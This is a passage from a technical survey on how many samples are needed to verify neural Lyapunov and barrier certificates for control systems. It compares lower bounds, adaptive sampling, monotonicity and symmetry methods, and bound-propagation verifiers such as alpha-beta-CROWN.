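The number of samples still grows exponentially if we accept a small risk of error. In the ten-dimensional box, a grid with four points along each axis, 2/3 apart, has 4^10 points, or about a million. Each point can be the center of a bump that rises from −1/2 to just above zero with slope L = √10/2, without any two bumps overlapping. N samples can hit at most N bumps, so at least one bump has a chance of at most N/4^10 of being hit. A verifier that always accepts the constant function −1/2 will also accept the function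 with this bump, unless a sample hits it. To be wrong with probability at most β, the verifier therefore needs at least (1 − β)·4^10 samples.

Published sample counts for random data also grow exponentially with dimension. Salamati and colleagues give the order as (vL/ε)^n, where v is the volume of the state set, but their formula for the probability of a ball implies v·(L/ε)^n. The difference is large for the ten-dimensional box, whose volume is 1,024. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) derives an error bound that shrinks like N^(−1/(n+2)), so halving the bound takes 2^(n+2) times as many samples, or 4,096 times as many for n = 10.

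### How far a better arrangement can help

The necessity proof requires a cover by balls but not a cubic grid. A volume calculation limits how much any other arrangement could save. The balls must together have at least the volume of the box, so

N ≥ (2R)^n/(v_n·(s/L)^n),

where v_n is the volume of the unit ball. For n = 10 and the exact constant, s/L = 1/√10, the box has volume 1,024 and v_10 is about 2.55. Each ball has a volume of about 2.55 × 10⁻⁵, so at least 4 × 10^7 samples are necessary when every sample returns −1/2.

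The cubic grid has 10^10 samples, about 250 times the volume bound. Each ball has to reach the corners of its cell, which are far from the centre in high dimensions, so most of the ball lies outside the cell and overlaps with other balls. The ratio of the grid count to the volume bound is 1.6 for n = 2, 4.9 for n = 4 and 17 for n = 6.

Mathematicians call this ratio the covering density. It is the average number of balls that contain a given point. A lattice is a regular pattern of points, not necessarily cubic, and *The Vallentin lattice L_6^c gives the thinnest lattice sphere covering* (2026) lists the best ones known. In ten dimensions, the lattice with the lowest known density has a density of about 5.15, compared with 249 for the cubic grid, so it would need about 48 times fewer samples on a very large domain.

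The saving on the box [−1, 1]^10 may be much smaller, because many of the balls that cover it have their centres outside. The box and the states within 1/√10 of it together fill about 10.5 times the box's volume. Some placement of the lattice therefore covers the box with at most about 2.2 × 10^9 points, roughly a fifth of the cubic count. The engineer can move each outside point to the nearest state in the box without moving it farther from any state it has to cover.

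Physicists searching for gravitational waves have a similar problem, because they compare the data with template signals that must cover a parameter space. *Template-based searches for gravitational waves* (2007) recommends the simple lattice A_n*, whose density is close to the best known in up to 17 dimensions. An engineer could also use this lattice for a covering check.

No arrangement of samples removes the exponential growth, because the volume bound itself grows roughly like (0.48n)^n. For n = 10, this bound is equivalent to 5.8 cells per axis instead of 10. *New upper bound for lattice covering by spheres* (2025) proves that some lattices have a covering density only slightly larger than n as n grows, so good arrangements come fairly close to the volume bound on large domains.

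### Recovering a reachable set from simulations

A related lower bound applies to estimating reachable sets, another problem in safety verification. The reachable set at time T contains every state the system can be in at that time if it starts in a given initial set. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, draw initial states independently at random, simulate each one until time T and estimate the reachable set from the endpoints. An estimate has accuracy r if every point in it is within r of the reachable set and every point of the reachable set is within r of the estimate.

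Here L is a Lipschitz constant for the velocity field, so the distance between two trajectories can grow by a factor of at most e^{LT}. Let the initial set have the same volume as a ball of radius R. For initial sets without sharp outward corners, and a sampling density that is nowhere too low, they prove that about (e^{LT}R/r)^n endpoints are enough to bring every reachable state within r of an endpoint, up to a logarithmic factor and a constant that depends on n. They also prove that if

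N < (e^{LT}R/r)^n·ln(1/(2δ))/2^(n+1),

then every estimator fails to reach accuracy r with probability greater than δ on at least one system of this kind. For R = 1, r = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and a flow that can double distances, this threshold is 115 endpoints in two dimensions and about 1.2 × 10^10 in ten.

The proof resembles the bump argument. The initial set is a large ball of radius R with a small hole cut out in one of two places. The flow expands everything by e^{LT}, so a hole with an initial radius slightly above 2e^{−LT}·r ends up with a radius above 2r, and no single estimate can be within r of both reachable sets. An endpoint distinguishes the two cases only if its trajectory started where one of them has its hole, which happens with probability only about (2e^{−LT}·r/R)^n per draw.

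The paper's two bounds match up to logarithmic factors in a fixed dimension, but under uniform sampling their constants differ by a factor of 2·8^n, or about two billion for n = 10. *Fundamental Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (Liu, Tabbara and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, reduces this factor to 2·4^n, which is still exponential in n.

The follow-up also allows initial sets with corners, such as boxes. It replaces L with a one-sided constant μ, which is negative when trajectories approach each other. For the velocity field −x, L is 1 but μ is −1, so the factor e^{nμT} shrinks as T grows. In an experiment on a spiral in the plane with μ = −1, the number of endpoints needed for a fixed accuracy fell from about 30,000 at T = 0 to about 100 at T = 2.75.

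Both papers test the effect of dimension on simulated robot arms with two, three and four links, which have four, six and eight state variables. They compare uniform sampling with an adversarial heuristic that moves initial states in directions meant to push the endpoints away from the existing ones. The follow-up fits the error to a power of the number of endpoints, using up to 3,000 of them. Its exponents imply the following costs of halving the error:

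| State variables | Exponent, uniform | Exponent, adversarial | Endpoints to halve the error, uniform | Endpoints to halve the error, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.333 | −0.422 | 8 times as many | 5 times as many |
| 6 | −0.253 | −0.287 | 15 times as many | 11 times as many |
| 8 | −0.216 | −0.234 | 25 times as many | 19 times as many |

With 3,000 endpoints, adversarial sampling reduced the error by 59 percent in four dimensions but by only 13 percent in eight. The first paper concludes from similar results that the curse of dimensionality cannot be avoided. The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion, because the experiments cover only three arms and one heuristic, and the theorem applies only to independent draws.

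These results do not give a lower bound on the number of samples needed to check a certificate, because the theorem concerns recovering the whole reachable set from random endpoints. A certificate needs only its inequalities to hold, and the engineer can choose where to evaluate them. The factor e^{nLT} also grows with the time horizon T when μ is positive and close to L, whereas checking a discrete-time certificate takes the same number of samples however long the system runs.

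### What the lower bounds leave open

The necessity proof assumes the worst case, in which every sample has the same small slack. In the running example, slack increases away from the origin. A sample at x_i rules out violations within a distance |c(x_i)|/L, which for n = 10 is 0.32 at the origin and 1.9 at a corner, so samples near the corners can be much farther apart.

Bachoc and colleagues measure this effect for individual functions. If c is at most −s, their result implies that proving c ≤ 0 takes a number of evaluations at most proportional to

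∫ dx/|c(x)|^n,

where the integral runs over X. For the running example with n = 10, the integral is more than 2,000 times smaller than for the constant function −1/2. They prove a lower bound of the same form, but it weakens as L approaches the true constant of c and becomes zero when the two are equal. It therefore says nothing about the running example with the exact constant.

The proof also allows c to be any function with Lipschitz constant L. In practice c comes from a particular B and f, and the engineer usually has a formula for B. There may be no f that produces u, the function that fits the samples but violates the condition. The lower bound does not apply to a solver that has formulas for both B and f, although Dawson and colleagues note that such a solver's running time typically grows exponentially with the number of neurons in the certificate.

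One more fact about c can remove the exponential growth. In the running example, c is concave, meaning that its graph never rises above any of its tangent planes. At the origin, c = −1/2 and the gradient is zero, so the tangent plane there is the constant −1/2, and c never exceeds it. An engineer who knows that c is concave can therefore prove the condition in any number of dimensions from one sample and its gradient.

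## How can the same proof be had with fewer samples?

The exponential lower bound describes the worst case, and an engineer can often use fewer samples, even without a formula for the dynamics. Some methods use slack that varies across the domain, and others use knowledge of the system, such as which variables cause others to increase.

### Smaller cells where the slack is small

A sample at x_i covers a ball of radius |c(x_i)|/L, so near a state x the engineer needs about one sample per volume (|c(x)|/L)^n. Integrating the number of samples per unit volume over the domain gives L^n times Bachoc and colleagues' integral.

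Bobiti and Lazar's splitting algorithm puts this into practice. Suppose it uses one global constant L and halves every side of a cell that fails, which gives 2^n smaller cells. In the running example with n = 10 and the exact constant L = √10/2, a cell that extends h from its centre along each axis needs a slack of 5h:

| h | Required slack | Cells sampled | Cells that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
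| 1/2 | 2.5 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 1/4 | 1.25 | 1,048,576 | 395,264 |
| 1/8 | 0.625 | 404,750,336 | 57,344 |
| 1/16 | 0.3125 | 58,720,256 | 0 |

The total is about 4.6 × 10^8 samples, 22 times fewer than the uniform grid's 10^10. The reduction estimated from the integral is more than 2,000-fold. The algorithm falls short of this because it replaces each failed cell with 1,024 new ones, even where slightly smaller cells would be enough.

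With n = 2 and the composition bound, the same algorithm saves no samples. Every cell fails until there are 64 of them, and then all 64 pass, so the 21 earlier samples only add to the total.

### Wider spacing deep inside the safe set

Mulagaleti and Del Prete (2025), in *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, gain slack by proving a weaker inequality than the one they check at the samples. Suppose every sample satisfies

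B(f(x_i)) ≤ (1 − α)·B(x_i) − δ.

For safety it is enough that no trajectory leaves the set where B ≤ 0. This follows from B(f(x)) ≤ (1 − α′)·B(x) on that set, for any α′ between α and 1. Where B is negative, a larger α′ makes the inequality easier to satisfy, and a sample's slack for it is at least

δ + (α′ − α)·|B(x_i)|.

The slack therefore grows with depth inside the safe set. Mulagaleti and Del Prete divide the set into shells according to the value of B. In a shell where B is at most γ ≤ 0, the covering lemma allows a covering radius of

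ε = [δ + (α′ − α)·|γ|] / [L_B·L_f + (1 − α′)·L_B].

In the running example, the weaker inequality with α′ = 1 can be proved from one sample in any number of dimensions. The safe set is the unit ball, with L_B = 2 and L_f = 1/2, and the inequality is B(f(x)) ≤ 0. At the origin, B(f(0)) = −1 and the Lipschitz constant is L_B·L_f = 1, so a sample there covers the whole ball. With α′ = α = 1/2, the slack at the origin is 1/2 and the constant is 2, so the same sample covers only a radius of 1/4. However, setting α′ = 1 removes the limit on how fast a trajectory can approach the edge of the safe set, so it could get there from deep inside in a single step.

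Mulagaleti and Del Prete tested the rule on a system with two state variables, a neural barrier function and a neural controller. They set α = 0.2 and compared one sampling density for the whole set with a separate density for each shell:

| α′ | Shells | Samples, one density | Samples, by shell | Time by shell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 32 | 2,788,210 | 273,676 | 15.1 s |
| 0.6 | 20 | 2,294,426 | 139,697 | 9.7 s |
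| 0.8 | 11 | 2,064,837 | 111,581 | 5.7 s |

More shells take longer because the program generates points in a larger region around each shell and discards those outside it.

The table probably exaggerates the saving. The safe set lies between circles of radius 0.4 and 2.8, and for α′ = 0.4 the paper's formulas allow a grid spacing of about 0.0048. At most about 1.03 million grid points fit between the circles at that spacing, so the table's 2.8 million is at least 2.7 times the number needed. Unless the counts by shell contain the same excess, the saving is at most a factor of four to seven, not 10 to 19. L_f is also uncertain, because the paper's suggested method estimates it by taking the largest slope among sampled pairs.

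Discarding the points outside a shell can leave states near its edges uncovered. The boundary formula makes the shells thinner towards the edge of the safe set. In the run with 32 shells, B varies by only a few millionths across the last one. Unless B is extremely flat there, this shell is far thinner than the grid spacing, and the few grid points inside it cannot cover it. The engineer can cover these states by also keeping the grid points within ε of the shell and checking directly that each has enough slack for the weaker inequality.

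The same edges cause an error in their theorem for random samples. A state is bad if it breaks the inequality required of the samples. The theorem bounds the radius of the largest ball containing only bad states, and its proof then assumes that every bad state is within about that radius of a good state in the same shell. A slightly larger ball around a bad state must contain some state that is not bad, but that state may lie outside the shell, where the samples give no information. For example, if a shell is 0.01 thick and a stretch of it 1 unit long is bad, the largest ball of bad states has radius 0.005, but the state in the middle of the stretch is about 0.5 from the nearest good state in the shell.

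A correct version would use the smallest volume that a ball centred in the shell shares with the shell, as κ(r) does for a box. For thin shells, this volume is much smaller than that of the whole ball, so the engineer needs many more draws. However, the paper's formula for the violation probability requires more draws than necessary. For a violation probability of 1 percent and a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁶, it requires 3,387 draws, compared with 1,375 from the formula for a fixed certificate.

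### Several samples for one region

In *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (2022), Zhou, Quartz and colleagues took samples on a uniform grid. *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis* reports that they used 3,000 × 3,000 = 9 million samples on a square of side 3 for the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard test system with two state variables. They first fitted an approximation to the unknown dynamics and bounded its error, then verified the Lyapunov function for every system within that error of the approximation.

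The later paper bounds the derivative of V directly. Since V has a formula and only f is unknown, each sample x_i gives the bound

∇V(x)·f(x) ≤ ∇V(x)·f(x_i) + ‖∇V(x)‖·L_f·‖x − x_i‖.

This uses the gradient of V at x itself, so it needs no Lipschitz constant for ∇V. The condition holds at a state if any one sample makes the right-hand side negative, even if that sample isn't the nearest. In the earlier example with samples at the two ends of [0, 1], the state 0.2 is closer to the left sample, but only the right one proves the condition there.

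The algorithm uses these bounds to decide where to sample next:

1. Divide the region into triangles with a sample at every corner, or tetrahedra in three dimensions.
2. In each triangle, let a solver search for a state where none of the corner samples gives a negative bound. The solver needs the formula for V but not the one for f.
3. If it finds such a state, simulate the system there. If V does not decrease, train a new V with this state added to the data. Otherwise add the state as a sample, which leads to smaller triangles around it.
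4. Stop when the solver finds no such state in any triangle.

For the Van der Pol oscillator, the algorithm proved the decrease with 488 samples on the ring 0.2 ≤ ‖x‖ ≤ 1.2. The ring has about half the area of Zhou and colleagues' square, so the sample density was about 9,000 times lower. The triangles' diameters ranged from 0.0225 to 0.578, and a square grid as fine as the smallest triangle would have about 17,000 points on the ring. By this estimate, uneven spacing reduced the number of samples by a factor of about 36, and the remaining factor of 250 came from other differences between the two methods.

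The largest systems in the tests had three state variables. The algorithm found Lyapunov functions and proved them valid for seven of eight polynomial systems when the region had radius 5, but for only four when it had radius 10. The largest successful proof in three dimensions used 44,415 samples. For one three-dimensional system, half a million samples were not enough for a proof even at radius 1, although a solver given the formula for f confirmed that the proposed function was valid.

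A neural network controller that reacted sharply to keep a pendulum upright caused a similar failure in two dimensions. It gave the closed loop a Lipschitz constant of about 12,750. The algorithm reached its minimum triangle size after 78,182 samples without finding a proof, although the function was again valid.

In most of these tests, finding V took far fewer samples than proving it valid. The Van der Pol function was found from 16 samples, and the function whose proof needed 44,415 samples was found from 56. As the dimension rises, the number of regions to check also grows faster than the number of samples. The method produced about two triangles per sample in two dimensions and more than six tetrahedra per sample in three. A standard way of dividing an n-dimensional cube gives n! pieces, which is about 3.6 million for n = 10.

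### Certificates that are affine between samples

Strong and colleagues also place their samples at the corners of triangles, but they choose a certificate B that is affine on each triangle, so its values at the corners determine the whole function. A ReLU network can represent this function, and the engineer can impose exact constraints on the corner values instead of penalising violations in a loss.

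Let x be a weighted average of the corners x_j, with weights λ_j. Because B is affine, B(x) is exactly the same weighted average of the values B(x_j). The covering argument is needed only for B(f(x)). If b bounds the slope of B and d is the diameter of the triangle, B(f(x)) exceeds the weighted average of the values B(f(x_j)) by at most b·L_f·d. It is therefore enough that every corner satisfies

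B(f(x_j)) − γ·B(x_j) + b·L_f·d < 0,

where γ ≥ 0 is a constant chosen separately for each triangle.

Choosing γ separately for each triangle is useful because the inequality matters only where B ≤ 0. In a triangle where B is negative at every corner, γ = 0 requires only that the next state be safe, which is Mulagaleti and Del Prete's case α′ = 1. Where B is positive at every corner, a large γ makes the inequality easy to satisfy. Triangles that cross the edge of the safe set are hard because a larger γ makes the inequality easier to satisfy at their positive corners but harder at their negative ones.

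The required slack omits the term (1 − α)·L_B found in an ordinary covering check, but it uses the diameter of the triangle instead of the covering radius. On a square grid cut into right triangles, the diameter is twice the covering radius, so the required slack is lower than with the composition bound only if L_f < 1 − α, which most systems don't satisfy.

A sharper estimate removes this disadvantage. Let R be the radius of the smallest ball that contains the triangle, and o its centre. The weighted average of the squared distances from x to the corners x_j equals the weighted average of ‖x_j − o‖² minus ‖x − o‖², so it is at most R². The average distance is therefore at most R, and b·L_f·R is enough slack. On the square grid, R equals the covering radius. The sharper estimate halves the required slack, so the engineer can double the spacing and use a quarter of the samples in two dimensions.

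When the system has a control input, Strong and colleagues choose the best of the inputs sampled at each corner. The diameter must then include the differences between the inputs chosen at the corners, so neighbouring corners with very different inputs need more slack. Because the optimisation adjusts B and the constants γ together, it is non-convex and converges only to a local optimum. Strong and colleagues demonstrate the method on systems with two state variables.

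### Monotone systems

A system is monotone if raising any state variable never lowers any variable at the next step. Formally, x ≤ y implies f(x) ≤ f(y), where x ≤ y means that every coordinate of x is at most the corresponding coordinate of y. Models of traffic networks and some chemical reactions have this property, and an engineer may know from the physics that a system is monotone without having a formula for f.

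*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) uses this knowledge in place of a Lipschitz constant. It requires the unsafe set to be upper closed, meaning that raising a variable in an unsafe state never makes the state safe. The paper proves that such a system is safe exactly when it has a monotone barrier function, so an engineer can search only among monotone functions without ruling out any safe system.

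Divide the domain into boxes, and let a be the lowest and b the highest corner of each box. It is enough to check that

- B(b) ≤ 0 for every box that meets the initial set,
- B(a) > 0 for every box that covers part of the unsafe set,
- if B(a) ≤ 0, then B(f(b)) ≤ 0, for every box.

For the third condition, take any x in the box with B(x) ≤ 0. Since a ≤ x, we have B(a) ≤ B(x) ≤ 0, so the check gives B(f(b)) ≤ 0. Since x ≤ b, we have B(f(x)) ≤ B(f(b)) ≤ 0. The proof uses no slack and no Lipschitz constant, so underestimating that constant cannot invalidate it.

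For example, restrict f(x) = x/2 to the box [0, 1]^n and call a state unsafe if any coordinate is at least 0.8. Let B be the largest coordinate minus 3/4. The highest corner of the whole box is (1, …, 1), and its next state is (1/2, …, 1/2), where B = −1/4. One simulated step therefore proves the third condition in any number of dimensions.

Often one step is not enough. The paper's K-step version requires only that if B ≤ 0 at K consecutive states, then B ≤ 0 at the next one. The engineer simulates K steps from the corners and checks that B ≤ 0 at the first K states starting from the highest corner of the initial set. In a traffic model with two road segments, four boxes were enough to prove safety with K = 100. With K = 1, the algorithm had to refine those four boxes into 103,000.

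The largest examples have thousands of state variables:

| System | State variables | K | Samples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway traffic | 1,000 | 50,000 | 151,001 | 9 minutes |
| Ribosome flow | 1,000 | 5,000 | 16,001 | 3.9 hours |
| Cooperating species | 2,000 | 100 | 2,301 | 1 minute |
| Oscillators on a power grid | 13,659 | 2 | 13,666 | 13 minutes |

Each of these counts equals n + 3K + 1. This matches a very coarse division, with one box for the initial set, one for the entire safe region and n for the unsafe set. The algorithm then simulates only three trajectories, from the highest corner of the initial set and from the lowest and highest corners of the safe region. The other n samples are the lowest corners of the unsafe boxes, where it evaluates B without running the simulator.

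The paper also proves that the number of simulator queries grows at most linearly with n, but the theorem assumes that the number of boxes does not depend on n. The examples don't satisfy this assumption, because their unsafe sets contain every state with at least one variable above a limit, and covering such a set takes at least n boxes. If one box contained a state where only the first variable is too high and another where only the second is, its lowest corner would be the origin, which is an initial state. These boxes need no simulation, so the number of queries stays low. The theorem does not guarantee this if the safe region has to be divided finely. The 103,000 boxes in the traffic example correspond to about 320 per axis, and the same fineness in ten dimensions would take about 10^25 boxes.

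On a population model with two species, the method needed nine samples and 5 seconds, while Anand and Zamani's Lipschitz method needed a million samples and 86 seconds. With three species, neither their method nor the solver-based tool FOSSIL finished within 12 hours.

The paper argues that requiring monotonicity loses little generality, because any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one. The embedding usually doubles the number of state variables by tracking an upper and a lower bound for each. To build it, the engineer has to know which variables raise the others and which lower them, and a simulator alone does not provide this. The bounds may also be so wide that the larger system is unsafe even though the original is safe.

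### Symmetry

Knowing that a system is symmetric can also make samples redundant. Suppose a transformation g, such as a reflection, maps the domain onto itself and preserves distances. If the dynamics satisfy f(g(x)) = g(f(x)) and B(g(x)) = B(x), then c(g(x)) = c(x), so a sample at x also gives the value of c at g(x). For a pendulum that behaves the same way on both sides, this halves the number of simulations.

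The running example has many more symmetries, because changing the sign of a coordinate or swapping two coordinates doesn't change c. For n = 10 and the exact constant, the grid has ten cells per axis, with centres at ±0.1, ±0.3, ±0.5, ±0.7 and ±0.9. At these centres, c depends only on how many coordinates have each of the five absolute values. This gives 1,001 combinations, so 1,001 simulations replace 10^10. With the composition bound, the grid has 40 cells per axis, and about 20 million simulations replace 10^16.

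The covering argument is unchanged, and every grid point still has a known value. But the symmetry must be exact, or the engineer must bound the error and add it to the required slack. A learned B must also have the same symmetry, which the engineer can build into the network.

### Networks of subsystems

If the condition splits into parts that each involve only a few variables, the engineer can check each part on its own small grid. In the running example,

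c(x) = Σ_i (−x_i²/4 − 1/(2n)).

Each term depends on one coordinate, with a slack of 1/(2n) and a Lipschitz constant of 1/2 on [−1, 1]. The grid formula gives n samples per coordinate, so n² samples in total prove the condition. For n = 10, this is 100 samples instead of 10^10.

Real subsystems influence each other. Zaker and colleagues treat the influence of the neighbours on subsystem i as an extra input d_i and look for a function B_i, called a storage certificate, that satisfies

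B_i(f_i(x_i, d_i)) ≤ λ·B_i(x_i) + q_i(x_i, d_i) + c_i,

with λ between 0 and 1 and c_i a constant. The quadratic term q_i accounts for the exchange with the neighbours. The certificate for the whole network is a weighted sum of the B_i. Earlier methods of this kind use the pattern of connections to show that the exchange terms cancel or are negative in total. Zaker and colleagues don't know the connections, so they bound each q_i over all sampled pairs of state and input, and require the weighted sum of these bounds, together with the slack and the Lipschitz terms, to be at most zero.

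In the building example, each room has one state variable, its temperature. The data set contains 12,000 samples of temperature and neighbour influence, with a covering radius of 0.0071. Since all rooms are identical, this one data set is enough for a network with infinitely many rooms. If the Lipschitz constants are right, the same certificate would pass with a covering radius up to 0.098, so a grid with almost 200 times fewer samples would be enough.

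The network theorem does not rule out a single subsystem entering its unsafe range. Zaker and colleagues define the network's unsafe set as the states in which every subsystem is in its own unsafe range, and a weighted sum can stay below its threshold while one room is far too warm.

The numbers in the building example support the stronger conclusion that each room is safe on its own, which makes the infinite sum unnecessary. The bound on q_i is about −10, so the inequality holds for each room without the exchange term, whatever its neighbours do within the allowed range. The other constants also meet the requirements for a single room. This conclusion again depends on the estimated constants being high enough.

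This approach works when the influence between subsystems is weak enough for each to tolerate any behaviour of its neighbours, or when the engineer can show that the exchanges between them balance. The number of samples grows exponentially with the number of state variables and inputs of a single subsystem. A subsystem that reacts separately to eight neighbours has at least eight inputs, so its grid alone may be too large.

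## When is it better to bound the condition over whole cells?

An engineer who has formulas for the certificate, the controller and the dynamics can use a program to compute an upper bound on c over a whole cell, instead of relying on sampled values. If this bound is at most zero on every cell of a division of X, the condition holds at every state. If the bound is positive on a cell, the program splits that cell and tries again, a procedure called branch and bound.

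The covering check is the crudest version of this method. Take a cell with centre x_m that extends a distance v_j to either side along axis j. The covering check uses the bound

c(x) ≤ c(x_m) + L·‖v‖.

A Lipschitz covering argument assumes that c could rise at the full rate L from the centre of any cell towards any corner. With formulas, we can instead use the actual slope in each cell and direction.

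### Second-order Taylor bounds

Let H bound the norm of the matrix of second derivatives of c over the cell. Taylor's theorem then gives

c(x) ≤ c(x_m) + Σ_j |∂c/∂x_j(x_m)|·v_j + ½·H·‖v‖².

Bobiti and Lazar's check uses a bound of this kind, which is why a single sample at the origin was enough to certify the whole square in the running example. For n = 10, H is still 1/2, but the last term can reach 2.5, so one cell is not enough. A grid with three cells per axis passes, using 59,049 cells in total, compared with 10^10 for the covering check with the exact constant.

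To see how large a cell can be in general, suppose c ≤ −s throughout the cell, and move from the centre to the corner where the gradient term is largest. On the way, c rises by at least the gradient term minus ½H‖v‖², yet at the corner it is still at most −s. The Taylor bound is therefore at most −s + H‖v‖², and the cell is certain to pass if

‖v‖ ≤ √(s/H).

The covering check is certain to pass only if ‖v‖ ≤ s/L. With L = H = 1 and s = 0.0001, this limit is 0.0001, compared with 0.01 for the bound over whole cells. In four dimensions, the larger limit reduces the number of cells by a factor of 100 million.

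The Taylor bound improves most on the covering check near a maximum of c inside the domain. The gradient vanishes there, so c hardly changes across a small cell, but the covering check still allows for a rise at the full rate L. The slack is also smallest near the maximum, so a verifier needs the smallest cells there. Where c rises at a rate close to L, the covering bound is already nearly exact. On very large cells, the curvature term can make the Taylor bound worse than the covering bound, so Wei and colleagues compute bounds of several orders and keep the tightest.

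### Interval arithmetic

Taylor bounds require smooth functions, but interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers, also works for ReLU networks. On the square in the running example, B(f(x)) lies between −1 and −1/2, and B(x)/2 lies between −1/2 and 1/2. B(f(x)) − B(x)/2 is therefore at most −1/2 + 1/2 = 0, which is just enough to prove the condition on the whole square.

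The true maximum is −1/2. The interval bound is higher because interval arithmetic bounds B(f(x)) and B(x)/2 separately, even though both depend on the same x. B(f(x)) is largest at the corners, while B(x)/2 is smallest at the origin. The clip block relu(x) − relu(x − 1) has the same problem. For x between 2 and 3, its two terms lie in [2, 3] and [1, 2], so interval arithmetic puts the output between 0 and 2, although it is always 1.

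### Linear bound propagation

Linear bound propagation preserves this shared dependence by bounding each operation above and below with linear functions of its inputs. For the clip block on [2, 3], both ReLU units are active, so the bounds are exact and the output is x − (x − 1) = 1. If a unit's input z can range from l < 0 to u > 0, the line from (l, 0) to (u, u) bounds its output from above, and any line αz with α between 0 and 1 bounds it from below.

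*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how the verifier α,β-CROWN combines these bounds. The verifier works backwards from the output, replacing each operation with its upper or lower line according to the sign of its coefficient. The result is a linear function of the state that bounds c over the cell, and its maximum over a box is at a corner. One pass takes about as long as computing a gradient. The lines depend on the range of each unit's input, which the verifier can find by running the same procedure on the earlier part of the network.

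For the running example, the table compares the upper bounds on c over the whole square and over its upper right quarter, [0, 1]². The last column gives the number of cells in the smallest uniform grid that passes for n = 10. The linear bounds use the tangent at the cell's centre as the lower line for each squared term.

| Method | Bound on [−1, 1]² | Bound on [0, 1]² | Cells for n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
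| Covering, composition bound | 3.5 | 1.375 | about 10^16 |
| Covering, exact constant | 0.5 | −0.125 | 10^10 |
| Interval arithmetic | 0 | 0 | about 2.8 × 10^8 |
| Second-order Taylor | 0 | −0.25 | 59,049 |
| Linear bounds | 0 | −0.25 | 59,049 |
| True maximum | −0.5 | −0.5 | – |

The linear bound depends on the choice of lines. On [0, 1]², moving each tangent point from 1/2 to 1/4 lowers the bound from −0.25 to about −0.44. The α in the verifier's name refers to a search for lines that improve the bound.

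If the bound is still too high, α,β-CROWN splits the cell along its longest side or along the side where the linear bound varies most. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of cells at once. The verifier also searches for counterexamples by gradient descent, so it can end with a proof, a counterexample or no decision within the time limit.

### From control conditions to boxes

α,β-CROWN checks boxes, but a region of attraction is usually a level set {V < ρ}. Li and colleagues therefore require one of two things at every state of a surrounding box: either V(x) ≥ ρ, or V falls by a given fraction and the next state lies in the box. A cell passes if the bounds prove one of these for the whole cell. This closes the gap that a grid check leaves at the edge of a level set when it tests only the points inside.

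A control barrier function requires only that a suitable input exists. In continuous time, if the input enters the dynamics linearly and its allowed values form a polytope, the best input is at one of the polytope's corners. The verifier can therefore check only the corners instead of the whole continuous range of inputs.

The equilibrium still needs separate treatment. One of the tutorial's code examples checks, with a tolerance, that V(f(x)) < 0.9·V(x) + 10⁻⁶. This proves only practical stability: trajectories that stay in the box approach the set where V ≤ 10⁻⁵. The tutorial gives mostly formulations and code, with few measurements. In one, a quadrotor model trained with the verifier's bounds took a fifth as long to verify as one trained on counterexamples.

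Linear bounds also suit systems with random noise, because the average of a linear function over a noise cell depends only on the cell's probability and the mean of the noise within it. *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti, 2022) uses this to certify a barrier network with three hidden layers of 128 units. The network certified that a vehicle model stays safe with probability at least 87 percent, while a method based on polynomial barriers gave no useful bound.

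### Satisfiability solvers

dReal, a satisfiability solver that engineers often use for Lyapunov functions, searches for counterexamples to nonlinear formulas by narrowing and splitting intervals. It works to a numerical tolerance, so a counterexample it reports may be a false alarm, but its proof that no counterexample exists is valid. For ReLU networks, other solvers encode each unit's on or off state exactly. In 2022, Mathiesen and colleagues put the practical limit of both kinds of solver at 20 to 30 neurons in two or three hidden layers. They described Lipschitz grids as able to handle large networks but very conservative.

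### A direct comparison with Lipschitz bounds

Wei and colleagues compared two versions of the same branch-and-bound program, one with Lipschitz bounds alone and one with higher-order bounds. Their Lipschitz-constrained networks provide the derivative bounds that the higher-order version needs. The simulated systems include bounded disturbances. The table shows average times over four trials on one graphics processor, for Lyapunov networks with one hidden layer of 128 tanh units.

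| System | State variables | Condition | Lipschitz bounds only | Higher-order bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | V > 0 | 0.16 s | 0.31 s |
| Pendulum | 2 | decrease | 0.17 s | 0.71 s |
| Cart with pole | 4 | V > 0 | over 4 h | 0.35 s |
| Cart with pole | 4 | decrease | over 4 h | 13 s |
| Robot arm | 8 | V > 0 | over 12 h | 9 s |
| Robot arm | 8 | decrease | over 12 h | 9.5 h |

In two dimensions the Lipschitz bounds were faster, because each one takes less computation and the number of cells stays manageable. For a network of given size, using first derivatives multiplies the computation per cell by about n, and using second derivatives by about n². In four dimensions or more, using derivatives reduced the number of cells enough to more than offset the extra computation.

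The improvement is so large for the condition V > 0 because V is both small and flat near the equilibrium. For V(x) = ‖x‖² on [−1, 1]^4, a sample 0.05 from the origin covers a radius of about 0.0006 with the global Lipschitz constant. With the gradient at the sample and the second-derivative bound, it covers a radius of about 0.02, 33 times as far.

Bounding over whole cells helps less with the decrease condition, because that condition contains the controller, which is not smooth due to its ReLU units and output limits. Wei and colleagues expand V and the dynamics by Taylor's theorem but bound the controller by its Lipschitz constant. This leaves a term proportional to the cell's width, so the √s rule no longer applies. Their bound still improves on the Lipschitz-only bound because it multiplies the controller's constant by the sensitivity at the cell's centre instead of the worst possible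 value.

This comparison partly favours the Lipschitz method, because branch and bound can use large cells where the slack is large and a uniform grid cannot. But the Lipschitz method could also have used tighter local constants, which makes the comparison less favourable to it.

The program's tolerance weakens some of the proofs, because the program can accept a condition after showing only that any violation is at most 10⁻⁶. For the cart, a quadrotor and the arm, the required rate of decrease at the edge of the excluded ball is smaller than this, so a run that relies on the tolerance doesn't prove that V decreases there. Requiring an extra 10⁻⁶ of decrease would fix this.

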